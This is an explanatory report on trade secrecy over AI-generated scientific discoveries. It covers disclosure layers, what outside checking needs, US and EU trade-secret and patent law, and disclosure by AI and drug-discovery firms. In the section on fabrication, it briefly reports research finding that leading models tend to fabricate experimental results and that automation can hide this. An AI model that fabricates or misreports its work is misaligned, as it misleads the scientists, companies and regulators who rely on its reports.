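# Trade secrecy over AI-generated scientific results and its cost to external safety scrutiny

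## What is kept secret, and what would checking it require?

An AI research agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that does scientific work in many steps with little human direction. It reads papers, proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it, and uses the output to decide what to try next. Some agents also send orders to robotic laboratories or to firms that run experiments for hire. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) uses the term "AI scientist" for a system that covers the whole cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, with minimal supervision. In practice, such a system tends to be a team of agents. An AI-generated result is a finding produced mainly by AI agents, whether a proof, a compound, a material or an analysis of a dataset.

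The company that runs the agents decides how much to publish, and it may prefer to keep the finding a trade secret. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its holder takes reasonable measures to keep secret. *Trade Secrets*, an overview by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, lists manufacturing processes, pharmaceutical test data and source code among its examples. US trade-secret statutes do not require a human creator, as the law firm Beck Reed Riden points out, so a discovery by an AI agent can in principle qualify. Often nobody checks whether the information does qualify. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law article, most companies simply assert trade secrecy, even where the information may not meet the definition.

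Science normally depends on external scrutiny, which is checking by people the holder of a result neither employs nor controls. When a company keeps part of its work secret, how much outsiders can still check depends on which part it withholds, what they want to find out, and who they are.

### The six disclosure layers

Suppose a drug company uses AI agents to look for a compound that slows scarring of the kidneys. (Sarah Tishler of Beck Reed Riden uses a similar example to ask who would own such a discovery.) The agents screen four million molecules on a computer, choose sixty, and order tests from a contract laboratory, on cells and then on mice. One compound, K-17, stands out because treated mice develop 40 per cent less scar tissue than untreated ones.

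The company can reveal or hide six things about this work separately:

- Existence: the fact that there is a result. The company may tell investors that it has a promising kidney drug, or tell nobody.
- The result itself: the chemical structure of K-17, and the claim about the mice.
- Evidence: the cell measurements, the tissue images and the score for every mouse, including any that the laboratory left out of the final count.
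- Method: how the agents ranked the molecules, what dose the mice received, which statistical test the agents applied.
- Run record: the logs, code, prompts and intermediate outputs that show what the agents did. The fifty-nine compounds that lost out are in here, along with any analysis that the agents tried and dropped.
- Model: the AI system, which an outsider would need in order to set the same search going again.

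Tomašev and colleagues propose a related division, in which AI scientists publish machine-readable packages with separate layers for the reasoning, the executable code, the evidence and the path the agent took, so that other agents can build on the work. Beyond these layers, a company that wants secrecy can also withhold the result, the model and even the fact that it has found anything.

The company could easily disclose one layer without the others. It could publish the structure of K-17 and keep the mouse data secret, or release the final analysis code and withhold the rest of the run record. With some findings, though, announcing the result discloses all of it. Tomašev and colleagues mention a molecule that has failed as a catalyst. Once its owner advertises the failure, every competitor has the information for free. Announcing K-17 would reveal less, because rivals would learn that some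 compound slows kidney scarring but would still have to find it.

Disclosing a layer does not guarantee that anyone can use it. The same paper warns that detailed agent logs may be illegible to human experts. For AI used in scientific writing, *Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) suggests a partial remedy, which is to treat the AI system as a documented component of the research so that others can inspect its configuration and provenance (where a result came from, including whose earlier work it used). It also acknowledges that transparency and confidentiality conflict, most sharply in research on security and privacy.

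### Is it correct?

An outsider who doubts the claim about K-17 can try to reproduce it, by getting the same result from the original data and code, or replicate it, by getting a consistent result from a new experiment with new data. Fields use these terms differently, and the definitions here follow the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019).

To reproduce the finding, a statistician would run the company's code on its mouse scores and check whether they give 40 per cent. This would catch a programming mistake or a misused test, but it could not show that the scores were right. To replicate the finding, another laboratory would make K-17, give it to its own mice and measure the scarring.

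Secrecy can block either check, depending on what the company withholds. If it publishes the compound's structure and dosing protocol but keeps its data, anyone with a laboratory can replicate the experiment, but nobody can reproduce the analysis. If it releases the data and code but identifies the compound only by a code name, outsiders can reproduce the analysis but not replicate the experiment. The National Academies note that proprietary data and code make transparency harder to achieve, which mainly concerns reproduction.

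Replication is the stronger test of whether a drug works, but a failed replication is hard to interpret. The second laboratory's mice may differ in some important way that nobody has noticed, one of the two teams may have made a mistake, or someone may have cheated. The National Academies say that sorting out these explanations takes further investigation, which is often not trivial. For K-17, investigators would need the evidence and the run record.

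### Was any of it fabricated?

Fabrication means reporting data that were never collected, or experiments or checks that were never run, whether a person or an AI agent does it. It differs from error because a fabricated result can still be correct. An agent could report a mouse experiment that it never ordered, and K-17 might still slow scarring. A replication would then succeed, and the fabrication would go unnoticed until someone relied on another number from the same fabricated experiment, such as a safe dose.

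Tomašev and colleagues cite research showing that leading models are prone to fabricating experimental results, and that more automation can hide such failures instead of removing them. A company that keeps its run records secret but seldom reads them could therefore deceive the public without knowing it.

Readers can detect some fabrication from the published paper alone, for example by looking up a reference and finding that the cited paper does not exist. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reports an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers that found one fabricated reference per 277 papers in the first weeks of 2026, compared with one per 2,828 in 2023. No similar public record would reveal an invented mouse experiment. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a study of flaws in AI-run research, warns that readers who have only the final paper may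 miss many methodological problems. It asks developers to document the whole workflow in trace logs that other researchers can inspect. Those logs are the run record, which a company has little commercial reason to share.

### Is it dangerous?

A hazardous finding is a result that could cause serious harm if misused, or one that shows a product or process to be harmful. The work on K-17 could contain both kinds. One of the fifty-nine losing compounds might be a potent poison, and K-17 itself might damage the heart at twice the planned dose.

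A toxicologist who saw the structure and the animal data could probably spot the heart problem. A reviewer who received only the finished dossier on K-17 would miss the poison, because the company never regarded it as a result and it appears only in the run record. Wider disclosure is not clearly better here either. Errors are found faster when more people look, but publishing the recipe for a poison lets more people make it.

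### What each check needs

The table gives the least that an outsider would need for each check. Every cell assumes that the outsider already knows the result exists.

| Type of result | Is it correct? | Was any of it fabricated? | Is it dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | The result, meaning the full proof | The result, for the proof; the run record, for claims about how the AI found it | The result |
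| Computational prediction, such as a new crystal structure | Evidence and code, to reproduce the calculation; the result and a physical test, to learn whether the prediction is true | Evidence and run record | The result; also the method or model, if they could yield further hazards |
| Laboratory finding, such as K-17 in mice | The result and method, to replicate; evidence and code, to reproduce the analysis | Evidence and run record, compared with the laboratory's own records | The result and evidence; the run record, for hazards among discarded leads |

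Mathematical proofs are easy to check even when the company that produced them keeps its methods secret. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI proof of Valiant's conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. Both came with code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this certifies correctness well beyond what journals normally demand. A human still has to confirm that the formal statement in Lean matches the intended theorem, but needs only the published proof to do so. Both companies could therefore have kept their models, prompts and logs secret without weakening anyone's grounds for believing the theorem.

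Computational predictions are harder to check. AI systems can predict millions of new crystal structures, but Tomašev and colleagues say that verifying them requires computationally intensive quantum-mechanical calculations, followed by making the material and measuring it. Simulation is less demanding, but it only approximates the physical process, and AI agents are good at finding solutions that score well in a simulator but fail outside it. An outsider could therefore reproduce a prediction perfectly even though it is false.

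Much of the difficulty of checking laboratory findings has nothing to do with secrecy. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no effort, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Even if the company published all six layers of K-17 tomorrow, the mouse data would have to be followed by years of clinical trials before anyone knew whether the drug helps patients. Trade secrecy doesn't cause that delay, but it does mean that fewer people can start the work and that they start with less information.

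The model appears in only one cell of the table. A chemist can test K-17 without the system that found it, and a second run of the same system might produce a different compound anyway. Outsiders would need the model mainly to test claims about the AI itself, such as the claim that it made the discovery unaided. So a company could keep its model completely secret and still allow most checks on its results. Commercial secrecy and checking conflict over the run record, because it holds the best evidence about fabrication and also shows competitors how the company works.

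### Secret from whom?

Information meets the secrecy requirement of trade-secret law if it is not generally known among, or accessible to, people in the relevant line of business, according to WIPO's guide to trade secrets. The holder can show it to employees, partners and reviewers under confidentiality agreements without losing legal protection.

A result can therefore be closed to one group and open to another. The company with K-17 might send a regulator its full toxicity data, let a few independent kidney specialists read the mouse results under a confidentiality agreement, hide the structure from rivals, and tell the public only that it has a drug in development. In a similar real case, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported weaknesses in widely used cryptography to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose, though the concern was security more than trade secrecy.

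The four groups differ in how well they can check K-17. Rival drug companies have the laboratories and the motive to find fault with it, but the secret is meant to exclude them. They may still develop the same information independently, which WIPO notes the owner of a trade secret has no right to stop. Regulators can have legal power to demand data, but only within their remit. Independent experts have the skill, but often have difficulty publishing what they find. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, out of concern for trade secrets. If a company can strike out an expert's findings, that expert is not wholly independent, even without being employed by the company. The public mostly has to decide which of the other groups to trust.

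### Results that nobody has announced

Outsiders cannot count the results a company never announced, but they can count its publications. John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues did so for all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies valued at more than a billion dollars) that existed between 1998 and 2025. Xu Yue's (许悦, 2026) *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper") reports that more than half had never produced a paper with one of their own researchers as first or corresponding author. Ioannidis asked how anyone could judge, without publications, whether the companies' claims were true and reproducible.

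The study's publication count does not measure secrecy. A company without papers may be hiding discoveries, may have made none, or may have released its work in blog posts and technical reports, which the study did not track. Calculating the share of AI-generated results that companies withhold would require the total number of results, which only the companies could supply.

The cryptographic weaknesses show how suddenly a withheld result can become public. On November 29, 2026, six days before the two companies' statement, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) described researchers organising to assess possible AI advances in code-breaking. They were working from online speculation, and no public evidence had confirmed a practical break. If the companies and the government had stayed silent, a survey of withheld results would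 have missed the case. Most of the usable evidence therefore comes from results that companies partly disclosed, and from older fields such as drug regulation, where outsiders have long worked with confidential data. Partly disclosed results are a skewed sample, because somebody chose to reveal them or failed to keep them hidden, and outsiders cannot tell how far the fully secret ones differ.

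## Can a company legally keep an AI's discovery as a trade secret?

A company can probably keep an AI's discovery as a trade secret in both the United States and the European Union. Trade-secret law in both places protects information because it is valuable and its holder guards it, regardless of who or what produced it. But no court is known to have ruled on a discovery that an AI system made on its own, so this answer rests on the statutes' wording and lawyers' arguments about them.

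### Three definitions without a creator

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. The definition, in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, covers "all forms and types" of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have independent economic value, actual or potential, because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily ascertain it by proper means. Before 2016, the definition referred to what the public knew. Now K-17, the imaginary kidney compound, would lose protection if rival drug companies all knew its structure, even if no patient had ever heard of it.

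Nearly every US state has also adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law with almost the same definition. In comments included with the text that WIPO hosts, the drafters explain that they dropped an older rule requiring a business to use a secret continuously. A company can therefore protect a discovery it has not yet had the chance to use, which helps when AI agents produce candidates faster than anyone can test them.

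The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) sets much the same requirements. The information must not be generally known or "readily accessible" to people who normally deal with that kind of information, and the person lawfully in control of it must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. Member states may protect secrets more strongly than the directive requires. A recital (an introductory passage that guides interpretation) also mentions a "legitimate interest" in confidentiality. The definition omits that phrase, so it is unclear whether a company with a bad reason for secrecy would lose protection.

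None of these definitions mentions a creator. In *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024), the law professor John Sprankling concludes that AI-generated information qualifies under both US statutes. US patent and copyright law rest on a clause of the Constitution about "authors and inventors", but Congress passed the federal trade-secret statute under its power over interstate commerce, which isn't about rewarding human creativity. Sprankling also thinks a human-only rule would be unworkable. Nobody registers trade secrets, so no official could check where one came from, and a company could credit the AI's work to an employee.

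Ending legal protection for AI discoveries, on the ground that an AI system needs no legal reward to invent things, would not make them free for everyone because, as Sprankling points out, companies would not publish them anyway. A company could no longer sue over theft, but it could still keep its files closed. It might even show them to fewer people. The directive's recitals defend trade secrets partly on the ground that they let businesses and research institutions exchange knowledge safely.

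The lack of registration reduces external scrutiny. A patent examiner reads every application, but as Sprankling points out, only the owner scrutinizes a trade secret unless somebody goes to court.

### Patents need a human inventor and a published recipe

A patent is the usual alternative to trade secrecy, but an AI-generated discovery may not qualify for one. Stephen Thaler applied for two US patents and named his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor. The Patent Office refused, and the Federal Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The Patent Act calls inventors "individuals", and the court gave the word its ordinary meaning, human beings, according to Alston & Bird's *Patent Case Summaries August 10, 2022* (2022).

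Thaler had named no human inventor, but most companies will have people somewhere in the process. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) classes AI systems as tools, comparable to laboratory equipment. A natural person must have conceived the invention, which means having "a specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem at hand". A general goal or research plan is not enough. The guidance replaced a 2024 version that based inventorship on whether a human had made a significant contribution.

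The chemists behind K-17 wanted a drug that slows scarring, and the agents found the molecule. The guidance does not settle whether a chemist who reads the structure off a screen and understands it has conceived the invention. The patent office generally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors, so the company might well get its patent. A competitor could still challenge the patent in court, perhaps using the run record as evidence that no human had the idea. By then the structure would be public. The prefatory note to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act describes the same risk for ordinary patents. If a court invalidates one, the company has disclosed its invention to competitors and received nothing in return.

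US law requires a patent application to describe the invention well enough for a person skilled in the field to make and use it, and European law has a similar rule. The application can be published as soon as 18 months after filing. In return, the owner gets a monopoly that normally ends twenty years after filing. An application for K-17 would therefore disclose the result and part of the method, but it would not need to include individual mouse scores, the fifty-nine losing compounds or the agents' logs. Outsiders could replicate the experiment from a patent, but they would have little evidence for investigating suspected fabrication. If the company chooses secrecy instead, they may be unable to replicate the experiment or investigate fabrication.

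### Who the owner would be

Federal law defines a trade secret's owner as the person or entity that holds "rightful legal or equitable title" to the secret, or a licence to it. This definition is nearly circular because it does not explain how anyone first acquires title. The European directive avoids the problem by defining the holder as whoever lawfully controls the information.

Sprankling rejects the idea that an AI system could own its discovery, because it cannot license a secret, sue over one or bear responsibility for harm, though he concedes that the word "entity" might, at a stretch, cover an AI system. If a company runs its own private system, he would make the company the owner, much as employers own what their employees write at work. If the discovery comes from a public system, he would make the user the owner, unless the vendor did significantly more than provide access. (Beck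 Reed Riden summarises him as favouring the system's owner, which fits only the private case.) In practice, contracts will settle most ownership questions. Beck Reed Riden says that every major AI platform assigns its output to the user, and that standard employment agreements usually transfer ownership from the employee to the firm.

Trade-secret law has no originality requirement, so a company need not have invented what it protects, but it must be the rightful owner. Camilla Hrdy, another trade-secret scholar, argues in Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025) that an AI vendor would not rightfully own a secret it took from a user without permission. She adds that the user might find this very hard to detect.

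### Secrets that nobody at the company knows

John Villasenor argues in Brookings' *Can AI systems create trade secrets that no human is aware of?* (2024) that if an AI agent records a valuable formula in a log no employee has opened, the company already owns it as a trade secret. The statutes define a trade secret by what other people do not know, and they do not require the owner to know it. He adds that if the formula were unprotected until somebody read it, a rogue employee could copy it from the system and sell it to a competitor without facing a claim for misappropriation, the legal term for wrongfully taking, using or disclosing a secret.

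This seems right for US law. The "reasonable measures" condition is not hard to meet either, because a company can protect a whole server without knowing everything on it. Beck Reed Riden advises companies to apply access controls, encryption and logging to all AI output for this reason.

Enforcing such a right is harder, because a plaintiff must describe the secret in enough detail to separate it from general knowledge in the trade. A federal appeals court repeated this long-standing rule in 2021. Villasenor infers that it would not be enough for a company to tell a judge that the defendant stole an algorithm that works well but that nobody understands. In 2023, a Texas federal court rejected a claim that described the secrets only as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or "proprietary software", as Beck Reed Riden reports. How soon a plaintiff must provide the detail may depend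 on where the company sues, because federal appeals courts now disagree about it, according to Thompson Hine's *Trade Secret Quarterly* (2026).

The rule gives companies a reason to keep good run records and read them, since they may need to describe a secret in court. If nobody reads the records and one of the candidates rejected in favor of K-17 is a poison, the company could own that information for years without knowing it.

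### Secrets developed through a chatbot

A company that rents its AI system has to worry about what it reveals to the vendor. In *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, Rebecca Trinidad, who represented herself, said that she had developed several "protocols and frameworks" for AI agents in ChatGPT and that OpenAI had turned them into products. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed her trade-secret claim in January 2026. By her own account, she had developed the material using ChatGPT, which meant sharing it with a company that had no duty to keep it confidential. She had also described no measures to protect it.

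Trinidad replied that OpenAI's terms of use made her the owner of ChatGPT's output. The judge answered that the information also had to be secret. Trinidad then argued that the terms were an unfair contract she had no chance to negotiate. The judge rejected this too, because by accepting the terms she had agreed to disclose her ideas, whether or not the contract was enforceable.

IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) pairs the decision with *United States v. Heppner*, in which a New York judge refused attorney-client privilege to documents made with a public AI tool. It concludes that the law does not protect confidential information shared with a public AI platform. Two trial-court rulings, one of which was not about trade secrets, are weak support for such a broad conclusion. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Secret Safe with AI?* (2026)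 more carefully says that the outcome depends heavily on the platform's terms, technical set-up and confidentiality controls. Business accounts usually come with a promise of confidentiality, so a drug company that used one could probably protect K-17. An AI developer that runs its own agents on its own servers hardly faces this problem.

*Trinidad* did not decide whether a secret can originate with an AI system. Beck Reed Riden, writing after the ruling, knew of no reported case on who owns a secret that an AI system generated autonomously. The newer AI cases concern other issues. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI over poached employees and source code (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026). In September a Texas appeals court ruled in *CreateAI v. Bot Auto*, a dispute over self-driving truck technology,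 including methods of labelling road data.

### Theorems, facts of nature, pills and failures

The statutes do not mention theorems, but they cover "scientific" information, "formulas" and "methods", terms broad enough to include a theorem and its proof. Unlike US patent law, trade-secret law does not exclude abstract ideas. The harder requirement to meet is that the information have economic value because it is secret. A fast new way to factor large numbers would be worth a great deal for as long as rivals lacked it. A proof of Valiant's conjecture would mostly bring prestige, and only once its owner published it, so it would probably fail this requirement unless it contained a technique with a commercial use. The threshold is low, however, since a standard summary of US case law quoted by Sprankling requires only an advantage that is "more than trivial".

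A fact of nature can more easily qualify as a trade secret. Suppose the agents find that blocking a certain protein stops kidney scarring. Nobody can patent that natural fact in the United States, but the company can keep it as a trade secret. Sprankling thinks AI weather forecasts easily qualify, and he suggests new crystals predicted by AI could too, though he considers them unpatentable. But the company would not own the fact. The European directive's recitals rule out any exclusive right to information held as a trade secret. The company could sue somebody who stole the finding from its files, but another laboratory that made the same discovery independently could use it, publish it or test whether it was true.

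Selling a product can give the secret away. Once K-17 is in a pill, a chemist can buy the pill and work out the structure. The two US statutes and the directive allow this kind of reverse engineering, although European law lets a contract forbid it in some cases. The commentary to the Uniform Act cites a case in which the court refused to protect a camera's maker because a competitor could have taken the camera apart and understood it within days. If reverse engineering is slow and expensive, the secret survives, and the person who did it may hold the same secret too.

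Even somebody who stole the structure would owe less once the pill was on sale, because courts try to cancel only the thief's head start over honest competitors. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* describes a 2025 case in which the Federal Circuit measured that head start from the date when reverse engineering became possible, whether or not the defendant ever tried it. Outsiders can test the molecule in a pill, but the company can still keep the mouse scores and the failed compounds secret.

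Those failures, which lawyers call negative know-how, can be trade secrets in their own right. The Uniform Act's drafters say its definition covers the results of "lengthy and expensive research" proving that a process will not work, because a competitor could use them to avoid repeating the research. They cite an earlier case in which a court imposed liability for development costs saved on a product that never reached the market. The federal statute does not mention failures, but "all forms and types" of scientific information should include them. The directive does not mention them either, though one of its recitals treats information as commercially valuable if a leak would damage the holder's "scientific and technical potential".

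Negative know-how matters more for outside checking than any of the other cases. Knowing which analyses the agents tried and dropped, and any experiment in which K-17 damaged the heart, would save a rival time and money, so the company could plausibly claim both as trade secrets. Sprankling suggests that an AI-designed biological weapon, and even the knowledge that it exists, might also qualify. He argues that it would have economic value because the holder could invest in medical companies that would profit from an attack. That argument is strained, but the definition of a trade secret doesn't exclude information for being dangerous.

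### Could another AI simply find it again?

The owner of a trade secret cannot stop others from discovering it independently, so two companies can hold the same secret. Either may normally publish it, which ends the secret for both. With AI, this could happen quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI released their proofs of Valiant's conjecture in the same month, so if one had withheld its proof, the other's release would have made the secrecy pointless.

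It is harder to say whether a company can protect a discovery that nobody else has made but any good model could. US law denies protection to information that is "readily ascertainable" by proper means, and neither statute defines the phrase. The Uniform Act's drafters mention trade journals and reference books as sources of such information. Courts mostly look at how much time, effort and money it would take to obtain the information. Sprankling expects them to start measuring that effort by what AI can do. He argues that a customer list that once took hundreds of hours of phone calls to compile is no longer legally a trade secret if a similar system with a similar prompt would produce the same list.

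The company that sues has the burden of proof, and Sprankling thinks it may have to show that no publicly available system would give the same answer to a similar prompt. A company with a private model much stronger than the public ones could show this, at least until the public models caught up. One that used a public model might have to rely on the length and complexity of its prompt. Beck Reed Riden notes that the standard has not yet changed and advises companies to keep reassessing what a single prompt can now reveal.

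A rival's model might well put K-17 on a list of sixty promising molecules, but the rival would still have to pay for cell and mouse tests to learn which of them worked. Laboratory findings should therefore stay protected longer than purely computational results. The European wording may also protect companies better. It excludes information that is "readily accessible", and a company could argue that an answer no model has yet produced is not accessible to anybody. No court seems to have tested that argument.

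Methods are also vulnerable because they go out of date. Brown (2026), in *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?*, uses the *CreateAI* case to show how know-how developed at great expense for one generation of machine learning can be worth much less in the next. A secret that loses its value can lose its legal protection too. But the owner doesn't have to announce this, and Sprankling expects many secrets to survive after they stop meeting the legal test, because nobody challenges them in court.

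An outside scientist who wants to check K-17 can try to rediscover it, with or without AI. The federal statute expressly treats independent derivation as lawful. Collecting the company's own data in bulk is riskier. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a bot copied more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days, and a federal appeals court held that this might be improper even though anyone could look up the quotes by hand. Sprankling thinks courts will generally accept the use of AI to uncover secrets. Hrdy is less sure, because her research with two colleagues suggests that judges and jurors are more likely to find misappropriation when the defendant used AI.

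The scientist has much less freedom with a leaked run record. Under the federal statute, disclosing a secret is misappropriation if the person knows, or has reason to know, that it came from somebody who owed a duty of secrecy. If the misappropriation is wilful and malicious, a court can add a penalty of up to twice the damages. Unless an exception for whistleblowers or legally required disclosure applies, an outsider is therefore safer repeating the whole experiment than publishing a leaked log that could show whether the company ever ran it.

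## What do AI companies publish, and what do they keep back?

The law lets a company keep secret nearly everything its agents find, but most of the big AI companies publish something. What they publish seems to depend on what they sell. Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, hopes to make money from medicines. In 2026 it published accuracy scores for its AI system but kept the methods secret and said little about its molecules. Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell access to their models, published theorems.

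### The IsoDDE report

In February 2026 Isomorphic released a 27-page technical report on its drug design engine, IsoDDE, a group of AI models that predict how possible drugs interact with proteins. Because IsoDDE is a tool for making discoveries, the result here is the company's claim about its accuracy. Earlier systems from the same family were more open. According to Endpoints News, AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was fully open-source, and AlphaFold 3 came with restrictions on its use.

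Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, often in a pocket on its surface. A public benchmark called Runs N' Poses tests whether a model can predict how a drug and a protein fit together. Isomorphic reported a success rate of 50 per cent on the cases least like the training data, compared with 23 per cent for AlphaFold 3.

Isomorphic Labs (2026) also tested IsoDDE on 334 structures of antibodies attached to their targets. It counted a prediction as a success only if it scored above 0.8 on DockQ, a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely a predicted contact surface matches the real one. IsoDDE succeeded 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as often as Boltz-2, an open model from MIT. The second ratio means that Boltz-2 can have succeeded in at most about 5 per cent of cases, so it was a weak comparison for IsoDDE on this task.

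Isomorphic's other big claim was that IsoDDE predicts how strongly a drug binds better than every deep-learning method on three public benchmarks. The company said it could also beat physics-based simulation, the slow and expensive industry standard. Unlike those simulations, IsoDDE doesn't need an experimentally measured structure to start from.

Isomorphic's most vivid example is cereblon, a protein that helps cells mark damaged proteins for disposal. For fifteen years chemists knew one main way to drug it, through the pocket where thalidomide binds. Then an experimental team found a second pocket that stays hidden until a drug opens it. IsoDDE located both pockets from the protein's sequence alone. When it was also given the drugs, it placed them with average errors of 0.12 and 0.33 ångströms, according to Clinical Laboratory International. Both errors are well under the width of an atom.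 But this was a retrospective test, run after the experimental team had found the second pocket. A prediction published before the experiment would be much better evidence.

Isomorphic Labs disclosed two of the six disclosure layers, the existence of its system and the claimed result, and part of a third, the evidence. The February record of its *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026) on Zenodo, a public repository, contains one PDF and no separate file of predicted structures that outsiders could score again. The company did not disclose the method, the run record or the model. Its president, Max Jaderberg, attributed the gains to "a combination of compute, data [and] algorithms", and the company has no plans to explain further, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, a reprint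 of a Nature news story.

### What other scientists could judge

The scores impressed researchers working on the same problem. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, who builds open versions of AlphaFold, called IsoDDE "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4". He thought its success on unfamiliar molecules meant Isomorphic must have done something quite new. James Fraser of the University of California, San Francisco, told Endpoints News that the results had seemed far beyond those of other groups. Both were relying on Isomorphic's own numbers, and AlQuraishi added that "we know nothing of the details".

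Pat Walters, a veteran of computational drug discovery, told Endpoints News that Isomorphic had not described how it separated its training data from the data it held back for testing. That detail could change what the company's numbers mean. If near-copies of the test cases get into the training set, a model can score well by memorizing them, and Walters said such leakage is very easy when training a model to predict a drug's activity. Nobody outside the company can tell whether there was any leakage.

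Outsiders also disagreed about where the improvement came from. Diego del Alamo of the drug company Takeda noted that Isomorphic had sought access to pharmaceutical firms' private structural data, and that nobody knew how much this had helped. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubted that private data had been essential, because his own team was still getting gains from public data. If the improvement did depend on private data, an academic group trying to build an open equivalent could not match it by copying the algorithm alone.

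Ramy Farid, the head of Schrödinger, complained that Isomorphic had given too little detail about its comparison with physics-based methods, which "could easily lead to incorrect conclusions". Farid has a commercial interest in the dispute, because Schrödinger sells physics-based software. But readers of Isomorphic's report can't tell which of them is right, and Isomorphic could answer him by publishing the set-up of the comparison.

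Isomorphic's claim is about its model's accuracy, so checking it requires access to the model. The newsletter AI4Science's *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not* argued that third parties could not verify the claim without an API, a service through which they could send the model their own test cases. An API would have let them test IsoDDE without learning how it works, but they would have been testing only one version. Jaderberg said the company had built others, including some for its partners, that use different data from the version in the report.

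### Later releases, and a rival that anyone can test

No outside group is known to have tested IsoDDE since. The critics were responding to the February text. Isomorphic has posted a second version of it, and *OriDynamics* (2026), a paper on modelling how biological molecules move, cites that version. IsoDDE itself was still proprietary in November.

The closest thing to a check on IsoDDE came from a competitor. In July 2026 a team at Aureka AI released OpenDDE, an open model that predicts the same kinds of structures, and described it in *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026). In the team's test on 164 recently published antibody structures, OpenDDE predicted 66.4 per cent of the contact surfaces acceptably, against 51.0 per cent for the next best model. The team released its code, trained model and benchmarks, so anyone can repeat the test or look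 for new cases where the model fails, but nobody outside Isomorphic can run IsoDDE on the same 164 structures.

The team says that OpenDDE reaches "IsoDDE-level" accuracy, but it also reports a remaining gap in its analysis of antibody predictions. If an open model came that close in five months, Isomorphic's antibody scores look more believable than they did in February. This support is only indirect, and it doesn't extend to the claims about binding strength, which OpenDDE does not yet predict.

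Isomorphic disclosed less about the drugs themselves. In May Isomorphic Labs announced new funding with a statement from Jaderberg that "our drug design engine works" and had identified "viable candidates with unprecedented speed". In October Jaderberg published a five-year review. According to 新智元's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！* (2026) ("Hassabis's own team hands in its answers"), an excited account in the Chinese technology press, the review said that laboratory tests had confirmed the engine's designs, and it illustrated the engine's work on a protein identified only as "Target D". Chemists can't replicate an experiment without knowing which protein was used. In November Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported "positive preclinical results" in cancer and immunology, in a sentence that names no compound and gives no measurement.

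### Google DeepMind's publication rules

DeepMind became famous partly through its papers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had made publishing harder. The report was based on interviews with seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, the changes included a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research.

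Blocking unwelcome findings is worse than an embargo, which delays scrutiny by half a year. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's own models performed worse, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. If so, the published papers would give outsiders too good an impression of both companies' models, even though nothing in any individual paper would be false.

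The reported embargo covers generative AI, so it mainly restricts publication of methods and models. It does not obviously apply to a protein structure or a new material. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, head of the AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. Her comment is a prediction about how far the caution will spread, though IsoDDE, from DeepMind's sister company, is consistent with it.

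### Results announced by the companies that own the models

AI developers have shared mathematical results much more freely. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, tweeted that he had used the company's Claude Fable 5 model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that if a map built from polynomials changes volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. Alpöge gave a formula for a map in three variables that meets this condition but sends the points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to the same place, so no second map can send both of them back.

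Alpöge also linked to an online calculator for the arithmetic. *Frontier models, transparency and trust* (Hammersley, 2026) reports that other mathematicians confirmed the counterexample and that Terence Tao, one of the best known, was writing about it within a day. As with the proofs of Valiant's conjecture, nobody needed the prompts or logs to check the answer.

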